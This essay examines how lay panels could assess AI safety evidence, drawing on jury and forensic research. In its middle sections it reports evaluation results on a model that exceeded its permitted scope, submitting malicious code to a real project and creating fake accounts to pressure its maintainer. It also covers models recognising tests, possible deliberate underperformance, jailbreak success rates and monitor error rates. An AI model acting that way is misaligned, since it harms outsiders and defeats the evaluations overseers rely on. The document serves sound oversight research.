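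If a model completes a task, it can do that task under the stated conditions, but a failure may only show that the testers did not get the best out of it. The American contractor Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only one, Claude Mythos, finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap *harness*, software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. A panel that had seen only the first result might have cleared models that could complete the attack with one inexpensive addition. This is a problem for safety cases that argue a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, because they rely on failures as evidence.

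### Tests that a model may recognise

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, from other evaluations. In an alignment evaluation, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem that did not arise with the rats in the PCB cases.

AISI accidentally came across the behaviour it wanted to study. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

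Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 fully simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would try something similar. They also read the reasoning that each model wrote as it worked, to see why it had stopped when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
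|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
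| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical barriers |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could be due to better training or to better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the rate was much higher for Anthropic's later models. If Anthropic showed a panel the fall, the panel might well conclude that the company had fixed the problem. Mock jurors missed the same kind of confound in the harassment study, where it came from the two interviewers.

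Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment caused the fall. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. A lay panel could not settle that disagreement from the percentages alone, because both explanations predict the same ones.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model might attack an outsider only because it has concluded that the outsider doesn't exist, in which case 32% would be too high an estimate for real use. So a panel needs to know whether the model suspected that its behavior was being checked, which would tend to improve its score, or that nothing in the scenario was real, which would tend to worsen it.

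Two models can both score 0% for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected an attack as harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, which a more capable successor might get past. A panel would see this difference only if the report gave the models' reasons as well as their rates.

A panel also cannot rely on a model's answers to questions about right and wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes Mythos 5 was working from to add more and more evidence that its target was a real person. When they asked it directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

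Models may recognize tests most often where a panel most needs reliable results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model considered whether it was being tested, and that it did so more often in scenarios about matters such as resisting shutdown. Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use, but it still lists test awareness among its limitations.

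### Red-team reports and the rule of three

Suppose outside testers make 300 attempts to get malicious code out of a model, and every attempt fails. A panel may be tempted to conclude that the model never produces such code. But if an attempt had a small chance *p* of working, the testers could still have seen 300 refusals in a row, with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find out how large *p* could plausibly be, statisticians look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

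(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1%.

If safeguards never fail in a large number of attempts *n*, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. With no failures in 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1%, so the results are compatible with as many as 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. Testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

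The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such test series would come out clean. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the panel knew about the model beforehand.

If testers on another model made 1,000 attempts and four succeeded, the corresponding upper bound would be about 0.9%. A panel would probably prefer the report with no successful attempts, even though the upper bounds on the two failure rates are roughly the same.

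The same arithmetic limits how well testers can correct for test awareness. They can count only the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If it voiced suspicion in 80 of 100 runs and behaved well in the other 20, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 14%. The model might also have recognised the test in some of those 20 runs without writing so.

All these bounds are valid only if the attempts resemble later use, one attempt's result doesn't affect another's, and the testers notice every failure. Red-team tests seldom meet these conditions.

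The results of an AI safety test depend on which attacks the testers choose. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Most people don't write jailbreaks, so ordinary requests for help with hacking won't necessarily succeed 8.5% of the time. The share of attackers who fail could also be lower than 91.5%, because an attacker can keep trying. If each new prompt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

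Comparing the two models is more informative because both faced the same kind of test, but the result still applies only to that set of prompts. If a company has trained a model to resist prompts like those in its test set, the model may have improved less against attacks the company hasn't thought of. A random sample would represent all attacks, but nobody can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

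Repeating similar attacks makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose the 300 attempts were rewordings of ten basic attacks, and all versions of an attack would succeed or fail together. The panel would then have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be about 26%. Since lay people trust large samples, a report that gave only the total number of attempts could easily mislead them.

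Failures can also go unnoticed. If the testers would recognise only half of all successful attacks, the upper bound from 300 clean attempts doubles to 2%. Searches can also be incomplete, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The second search is much stronger evidence, mainly because it covered far more transcripts. A panel that reads "none found" should ask where people looked and whether their method had found the cases they already knew about.

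### Claims about a model's inner workings

The raw evidence for an interpretability claim consists of millions of numbers. Suppose a company reports that a pattern of activity linked to false statements never appeared inside its model during safety testing. The panel cannot look for the pattern, but it can ask what the analysts did that could have proved them wrong:

- **Prediction.** The analysts use the pattern to pick out false statements in new conversations, without knowing which statements are false. They report how many they missed and how many true statements they wrongly flagged. If the pattern misses half of the known falsehoods, its absence during safety testing means little.
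- **Intervention.** They suppress the pattern and see whether the model makes fewer false statements. Difficult questions might produce both the pattern and the falsehoods, in which case suppressing it would change little.
- **A control.** They apply the same method where it ought to find nothing. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which examined methods of highlighting the parts of a picture that a network relies on. Some popular methods produced much the same highlights after the researchers had replaced the network's learned values with random ones.

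Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask analysts to find it without telling them what it is. The results would give the analysts the kind of track record that Goldman valued.

A panel might feel more comfortable with the reasoning a model writes as it works, because anyone can read it. Järviniemi and colleagues used such text to argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability did not explain them well, and every invalid justification they found supported continuing the attack. This argument from rates and comparisons is sensible, but they acknowledge that the text comes from the model under study and that they have no clear way to verify it. They also selected the printed excerpts for clarity. A panel would probably remember a striking excerpt better than the rates,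 and would have to ask how typical it was.

There is evidence that technical detail about inner workings can make a poor explanation seem better. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining what someone else knows. The bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others. Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the brain region involved, which added nothing to the logic.

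Eighty-one adults without training in neuroscience rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Non-experts could tell good explanations from bad ones, but adding irrelevant neuroscience cut the gap between their ratings of the two from 1.59 points to 0.74. Students who had taken a cognitive neuroscience course were still susceptible. Experts were not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with irrelevant neuroscience added.

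The additions made the explanations longer, which may account for some of the effect. A later study, *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016), suggests that the effect isn't limited to neuroscience. It found that people preferred explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Interpretability claims explain a model's behaviour by its smaller parts, so they may have the same appeal. A safety panel might be more careful, because these participants only rated how satisfying a paragraph was, with nothing at stake and no critic to point out that the extra detail was irrelevant.

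### How doubts add up in a safety case

A panel could judge every piece of evidence correctly and still be too confident in the safety case that combines them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each:

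| Confidence in each of seven components | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99.3% | 95% |

A panelist who was 95% sure of each of seven components might feel 95% sure of the conclusion, when 70% would be right if the components were independent. Barrett and colleagues also tried adding up the doubts, a cautious method that holds even if the components are related. If the panelist were 99.3% sure of each component, the seven doubts of 0.7% would add up to 4.9%, leaving about 95% confidence in the conclusion. They think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% on claims that involve judgments about the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

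Several lines of evidence for the same claim reduce doubt less if they share an assumption. Suppose a capability test and a red-team exercise both depend on the model not deliberately underperforming, and there is a 5% chance that it was. Doubt about the conclusion then can't fall much below 5%, however many similar tests the developer adds. A reader who only counts the supporting reports would miss this.

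Barrett and colleagues also distinguish the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference can be very large. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues aims to show that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million. Suppose a panel is 99% confident in the argument, and thinks that if the argument is wrong, the chance could be one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about

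0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the limit. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. For aircraft software and car electronics, engineering standards specify how much checking is enough for a given level of danger, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard.

Other gaps lie in what an argument leaves out. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on the risk from AI systems that do AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail. It also found that the argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up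 research before fully automating it.

Lay readers might have noticed the small sample, but they would have been less likely to notice the overlooked possibility, because nothing in the text pointed to it. Buhl and colleagues expect someone to review a safety case before it reaches decision-makers, so a panel might have a critique like METR's to read alongside the case. The panel would then have to decide how much the critique mattered, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Anthropic issued another such report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models concerned was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

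### Evidence that the panel cannot see

METR could make that judgment because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the August report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was equally consistent with that estimate and with 1.3, and a lay reader would have had no way to tell which was closer.

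In November 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The study took more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

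That reason may be genuine, so a panel should not treat every redaction as an admission. Suppose a company redacts 60% of its favourable results, because they would help competitors, and 90% of its unfavourable ones. Learning that a result was redacted then multiplies the odds that it is unfavourable by only 1.5. If the company redacted both kinds equally often, a redaction would not change the odds at all. A panel doesn't know these rates, but a reviewer who has seen all the evidence can say whether the hidden part supports a different conclusion from the published part.

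The reviewer's freedom to report therefore matters. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also described in general terms what it could not show. A panel can ask for these assurances without understanding the evidence, and the answers differ from case to case. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, the reviewers stated that no further redacted information was important to their conclusions, except where noted. A panel could rely on the public text of that report much more than on that of the November study.

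Such assurances don't replace the evidence. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore could not check METR's judgment where it mattered most, and no opposing expert could argue for a different reading. The panel again has to choose whom to trust. METR took no payment for the work, which counts in its favour. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

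Marked redactions show readers that something was removed from a report, but they don't reveal evidence that was never in it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a separate private document with results from its internal monitoring, an internal review of the report and the list of survey questions. The public version of the report had only five redacted passages, so a panel that counted them would have underestimated how much evidence it was missing.

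Jurors are in a better position because each side in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other and use them to question witnesses. A court can keep trade secrets from the public while letting the opposing experts see them. A citizens' panel has no such power unless a law or an agreement provides it.

Technical methods can let an outsider test an AI model while both sides keep some material confidential. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double blind" test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Google could not see AVERI's questions, so it could not prepare the model for them, and AVERI could not see the model's internal values, which Google wanted to protect. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. A panel could therefore learn that an outsider had tested the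 model under good conditions, but not how the model had performed.

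## Which ways of presenting evidence help

Even when a company shares all its evidence with a panel, the members may struggle with technical terms, be misled by a percentage or miss a gap in the argument. Courts and psychologists have tried several ways to prevent this. Most of their experiments used DNA matches, fingerprints or medical tests, so applying the results to AI evidence takes some guesswork.

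### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, compared four aids courts could give jurors. At a courthouse in Delaware, they recruited 480 people who had come for jury duty but weren't needed, and formed 60 juries of eight. Every jury watched the same video of a bank robbery trial. The robber had thrown away a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, and their *mitochondrial DNA* matched the defendant's. People inherit this kind of DNA only from their mothers, and many people can share the same sequence, so a match is much weaker evidence than one of ordinary DNA. Each side called an expert, and the two disagreed about how many other people might match.

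Ten juries had no aids. The other fifty could take notes, and forty of these had something more:

- Ten could send written questions to DNA experts.
- Ten had a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions, which led from whether the match was sound to what it implied about the hairs.
- Ten had a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses.
- Ten had all of these.

Jurors answered eight factual questions about the DNA evidence before and after they discussed the case. The table gives the average number of right answers:

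| Aids | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

Jurors with all four aids scored about a third of a question higher than jurors with none, a gap that could be due to chance. Jurors with the checklist, the notebook or the full set reliably outscored only those with notes alone, who happened to score lowest. When Dann and colleagues compared all juries that had notebooks with all those that didn't, the juries with notebooks did slightly but reliably better. The checklist fell just short of a reliable advantage. Jurors' education predicted their scores far better than any aid did.

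Dann and colleagues think notebooks and checklists may have done better than note-taking and questions because they give jurors guidance from people who know the subject, whereas notes and questions depend on the juror's own initiative. Only about a fifth of the jurors who could ask a question did so. But of the twenty juries that had a checklist, only two tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?*, a shorter account of the experiment, puts notebooks first among its five recommendations.

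Discussion improved jurors' understanding of some points but worsened it on another. The share who knew that this DNA doesn't come from both parents rose from 84% to 89%. But both experts had said that the match excluded at least 99% of the population, and many jurors concluded that there was only about a 1% chance that someone else had committed the crime, a mistake lawyers call the *prosecutor's fallacy*. In a city of 500,000 people, 1% is 5,000 possible sources, so the DNA alone does little to identify the robber. The share of jurors who correctly rejected the 1% conclusion fell from 43% before discussion to 32% after it. Some jurors may have reached 1% legitimately, by combining the DNA with other evidence.

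The trial in this experiment lasted about an hour, and notes would probably help more over several days, when people have more to remember. The eight questions also tested whether people understood the evidence, not whether they could tell good evidence from bad. Nobody had planted a flaw in either expert's work, so the results can't show whether a notebook would help a safety panel notice a confound.

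Since juries abandoned the optional checklist, organisers might do better to require written answers. American courts sometimes ask for a *special verdict*, in which the jury answers set questions instead of just naming the winner. The questions need careful wording. Hans describes a trial over polluted groundwater in which the jury asked what one question meant and the judge gave a confusing reply. The jury's answers then contradicted each other, and the verdict was set aside. Organisers could avoid this by testing the questions on a few lay people before the hearing.

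### Words, ratios and counts

When a safety report describes the strength of its evidence in words, readers may not understand them as the author meant. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) reviewed research on this problem. In one study, people barely distinguished between "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong" support. They also sometimes took weak evidence for one side as evidence for the other, which psychologists call the *weak evidence effect*. Forensic examiners often regard "match" as a cautious word, yet people found it about as convincing as odds of one in 10 million. Readers could similarly misunderstand a word such as "robust" in an AI report.

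Many statisticians want experts to give a *likelihood ratio* instead, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Goldman used this ratio to weigh experts' agreement. Readers should multiply their odds that the claim is true by the ratio. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers and found that people don't come close to doing this. A ratio of one million often led them to multiply their odds by less than ten. No format did consistently better than the others, whether it used ratios, match probabilities or words.

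Some of that caution is reasonable. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 comparisons, its reports can't multiply the odds by much more than 1,000, however rare the DNA is. People's own views of a method also seem to affect how they weigh its evidence. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) reports an experiment with 541 people, who gave DNA more weight than shoeprints when the ratios were the same. But an error rate of one in 1,000 wouldn't justify multiplying the odds by less than ten.

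Explaining what a likelihood ratio means hardly helps lay people understand it. In Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, some participants watched an expert explain the ratio and others didn't. The researchers excluded people who began at even odds and then gave the right answer, because the prosecutor's fallacy would have led them to the same answer. Of the rest, 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation changed their odds by the right amount, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. The explanation did not make the fallacy less common.

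Counts work better. Suppose an AI company runs a *monitor*, a program that checks users' sessions with a model and flags those that look harmful. One session in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. A panel might think that a flagged session is almost certainly harmful, but the numbers for 100,000 sessions show otherwise:

| Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
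|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged sessions are harmful, or about 8%. The same calculation with probabilities is

(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08.

Both methods give the same answer, but the counts also show the reason. Harmless sessions are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones. The counts also show the ten harmful sessions that the monitor missed. If a company told the panel that its monitor raises no alarm in 99% of harmless sessions, and a critic replied that 92% of the monitor's alarms are false, the panel could see from the table that both claims are true.

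The rate of one harmful session in 1,000 is probably the least certain number, because a company may know of few harmful sessions beyond those it has caught. If only one session in 10,000 were harmful, less than 1% of flagged sessions would be harmful. A panel should ask to see the table worked out for two or three different rates.

Psychologists call counts of this kind *natural frequencies* and have tested them for decades. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems with counts and 4% with probabilities. People with more education do better with either format, but counts still help them. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students gave the right answer 45% of the time with counts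 and 7% with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers gave the right answer 39% of the time with counts and 20% with probabilities.

This is a large improvement, but about three-quarters of the people in the meta-analysis still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. A report should therefore give the panel the completed table instead of leaving members to do the arithmetic. Fatigue may also matter, because in *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, counts no longer gave a clear advantage when people had to do a demanding memory task at the same time. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, reports mixed results for diagrams, so they are not a reliable substitute.

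Counts may also suit a single test better than a series. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, by Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, compares counts with likelihood ratios because of this concern. Two tests are still manageable. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates checked the 1,089 flagged sessions, it would flag 81 of the harmful ones and about ten of the harmless ones, so about 89% of the sessions flagged twice would be harmful. With five or six monitors, the table would be hard to follow.

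A count also needs a clear reference group. Eldridge gives the example of a 30% chance of rain, which people could take to mean 30% of the day, 30% of the area or 30% of days with that forecast. Similarly, readers of "The monitor misses 10%" need to be told whether that means 10% of harmful sessions, harmful users or attempted attacks.

### Teaching the panel beforehand

A tutorial before the hearing could give a panel the background that both sides take for granted. Judges in American patent cases often receive one. Hans describes a small study in which a Federal Judicial Center video about how patents work greatly increased viewers' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the patent office. A tutorial on AI safety would attract the same complaint of bias from developers or their critics, so both should see the script in advance.

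Knowledge does not necessarily make people better at judging evidence. Wiechert and colleagues' participants had to pass a quiz on a glossary of research terms but still gave no extra weight to replications or preregistered studies. People can also overestimate their understanding. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, who found explanations with jargon more satisfying even though they understood them less well. They assumed the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. Organisers should therefore test what a panel has learned, not just ask whether the tutorial was helpful.

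Teaching people what bad evidence looks like seems to work better. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that jurors don't notice when forensic experts break the official guidelines on testimony. Springer, of an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes one experiment behind this finding, in which mock jurors heard testimony with zero to five violations and noticed poor quality only when it was severe.

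In *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making*, 641 jury-eligible adults watched a mock trial, and some also saw an educational video about forensic science. The video changed how the quality of the testimony affected people's ratings. The researchers report in FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* that people who saw the video learned to identify poor testimony and rated it lower, but did not become distrustful of fingerprint evidence in general.

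This is an increase in sensitivity to quality, which ordinary opposing experts failed to produce. The opposing expert who succeeded with a visual demonstration was in effect also teaching. A video for a safety panel could show a few flawed AI tests and explain what was wrong with each. For example, it could explain why finding no dangerous capability doesn't mean the model has none, and why 300 attempts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

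The forensic result may not extend to confounds in AI tests. The jurors had to recognise testimony that broke a set of rules, which they could do by comparing the expert's words with the rules, but a confound may not show in the wording of a test report. Recognising one takes practice on varied examples, and a citizens' panel would have more time for that than a jury. Eldridge mentions a two-hour course that improved lay people's reasoning about probabilities but was too long for a courtroom. A panel that met over several weekends could easily fit it in.

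### Neutral experts and joint questioning

An expert who works for neither side could explain a dispute to the panel or tell its members who is right. American federal judges can appoint such an expert. Dann and colleagues' experiment tested a modest version of this, in which outside specialists answered jurors' questions instead of the two trial witnesses. Jurors who could consult the specialists did not understand the evidence reliably better than jurors without any aids, perhaps because so few asked questions.

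The main worry about a neutral expert who gives an opinion is that the panel will simply adopt it. That might improve the verdict. Suppose the expert would accept 90% of sound reports and 30% of flawed ones. A panel that always followed her would have a sensitivity of 60 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a panel that can barely tell sound reports from flawed ones. But whoever appointed her would then have more influence on the verdict than the twelve panel members, and the panel would adopt any bias she shared with the rest of her field.

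Organisers can reduce this risk by asking her to keep her opinion to herself until the members have written down theirs. Until then, she could check that the company's test logs are complete, explain what the two sides disagree about and answer questions. The panel would benefit less from her judgment, so this is not worth doing if its members can't follow the dispute even with her help.

Courts can also change when they hear the experts. In an ordinary trial, opposing experts may testify days or weeks apart. Hans relays Shari Diamond's suggestion that judges schedule them back to back so that jurors can compare them more easily. Some courts, notably in Australia, question the experts together. A panel's chair could likewise ask both sides' experts together how many of the 1,089 flagged sessions were harmless. If they didn't agree on 999, they would have to explain why immediately.

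Joint questioning makes it harder for an expert to avoid a point, but it also favours people who think and speak quickly, and Goldman considered quickness a weak sign of expertise. Hans says back-to-back testimony is likely to make experts easier to compare, but does not present this as a measured effect. The experiments on debate give some indirect support, since judges did best when each side could answer the other and the judges could check the decisive point themselves. To make such checks, a panel would need the logs during questioning.

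### Argument diagrams and AI assistants

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims branch off below it, and every branch should end in evidence. A simple one for malicious code might look like this:

- **Main claim:** The model cannot help an attacker write working malicious code.
  - **Claim:** The model fails at realistic attack tasks.
    - **Evidence:** It completed none of 200 test tasks.
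  - **Claim:** The testers got the best performance out of the model.
    - **Evidence:** None.

A panelist with no technical training can see that nothing supports the claim about the testers. In a hundred-page report, the same gap might be hard to find. But the panelist sees it only because somebody drew that branch. If the company had left the claim out, the diagram would look complete, and the panel could approve a model that a cheap piece of extra software would make dangerous. METR complained that Anthropic's February report overlooked a way for AI to speed up research, which is a missing branch of this kind. One remedy is to have a critic who hasn't seen the company's diagram draw another one showing what the company needs to prove. The panel could then compare the two.

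It is uncertain how well lay people would find gaps, even with a diagram. One discouraging sign is that no mock jury finished the checklist, which also set out the reasoning step by step. A diagram for a full safety case could have hundreds of boxes, so a panel would probably need a one-page summary, with more detail available on request.

An AI assistant could search the full report for contradictions and flag suspect claims for the panel. Some people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment caught an AI adviser's mistakes in a similar way, by questioning it until it contradicted itself. Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims, ten of them false, and the assistant flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. The panel would have about 58 claims to check instead of 1,000, but only eight of those would be false, and the assistant would miss the other two false claims.

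The panel would still have to decide whether the assistant or the report was right about each passage. If members couldn't check this themselves, they would again have to rely on trust, this time in either the company or the assistant. They should at least not use an assistant that the company supplies. Like a diagram, an assistant that checks only what is in the report may not reveal what the report omits.

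Mock trials may soon provide more direct evidence on how lay people handle AI. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project, plans to start two at the end of 2026 to see how the results of AI tools hold up in criminal cases. Specialists who reviewed the plans were more comfortable with AI transcription of a recording, which people can check against the original, than with object recognition based on a witness's description. They also warned that jurors might concentrate on the AI tool and overlook careless work by the people who used it. A safety panel could make the same mistake by studying a model's scores without asking how the testers ran the tests.

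The table rates each format based on the research so far. None of the experiments used AI safety evidence, so a panel's organisers would have to extrapolate from what is listed in the last column.

| Format | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Basis for use with AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Forgetting testimony | No gain in a one-hour mock trial | Extrapolated from courts |
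| Questions to experts | Not understanding a point | No reliable gain | Extrapolated from courts |
| Notebook or checklist | Losing track of terms and steps | Small gain in some comparisons | Extrapolated from courts |
| Likelihood ratio with an explanation | Misjudging the strength of evidence | Very little gain | Extrapolated from courts |
| Counts in a completed table | Misreading error rates when harm is rare | Strong for counts, though many people still make mistakes | Extrapolated from medical and other probability problems |
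| Tutorial with examples of poor evidence | Trusting flawed or overstated claims | Promising, from experiments on forensic testimony | Extrapolated from courts |
| Neutral expert | Depending on partisan advice | Mostly argument, with a risk of deference | Extrapolated from courts |
| Joint questioning | Being unable to compare experts | Mostly argument, with indirect support from debate experiments | Extrapolated from courts and debates |
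| Argument diagram | Overlooking unsupported claims | Mostly argument | Extrapolated from engineering |
| AI assistant | Having too much to check | Indirect, from people questioning AI advisers | Extrapolated from questions on law, medicine and grammar |

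## What happened when lay panels faced questions about AI

Lay panels have already dealt with a few real questions about automated systems. Most of the panels with binding power were juries in lawsuits over car crashes. Researchers and campaigners have also invited groups of citizens to discuss AI policy. Nobody knows the right answers in these cases, whereas the researchers in the debate experiments knew the answer to each question. The cases can therefore show what panels heard and what members thought important, but not how often such panels are right.

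### Two verdicts for Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It is much simpler than the models the twelve panelists would judge, but the jurors in three Autopilot trials still had to weigh vehicle data, internal safety documents and competing accounts of what the software did.

| Trial | Crash | What the jury had to decide | Result |
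|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, Los Angeles, April 2023 | A car hit a kerb on a city street, and the driver was hurt | Whether Autopilot or the airbag failed to perform safely, and whether Tesla hid facts | For Tesla |
| Molander, Riverside, October 2023 | A car left a freeway and hit a tree, killing the driver and injuring two passengers | Whether a manufacturing defect affected the steering | For Tesla, by 9 votes to 3 |
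| Benavides, Miami, August 2025 | A car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing one bystander and injuring another | Whether defects in Autopilot's design or warnings helped cause the crash | Tesla 33% at fault |

Justine Hsu blamed Autopilot for steering her car into the kerb and the airbag for breaking her jaw. Tesla answered that she had used Autopilot on city streets although the manual warned against it, according to KSL's *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash*. Three Tesla engineers testified.

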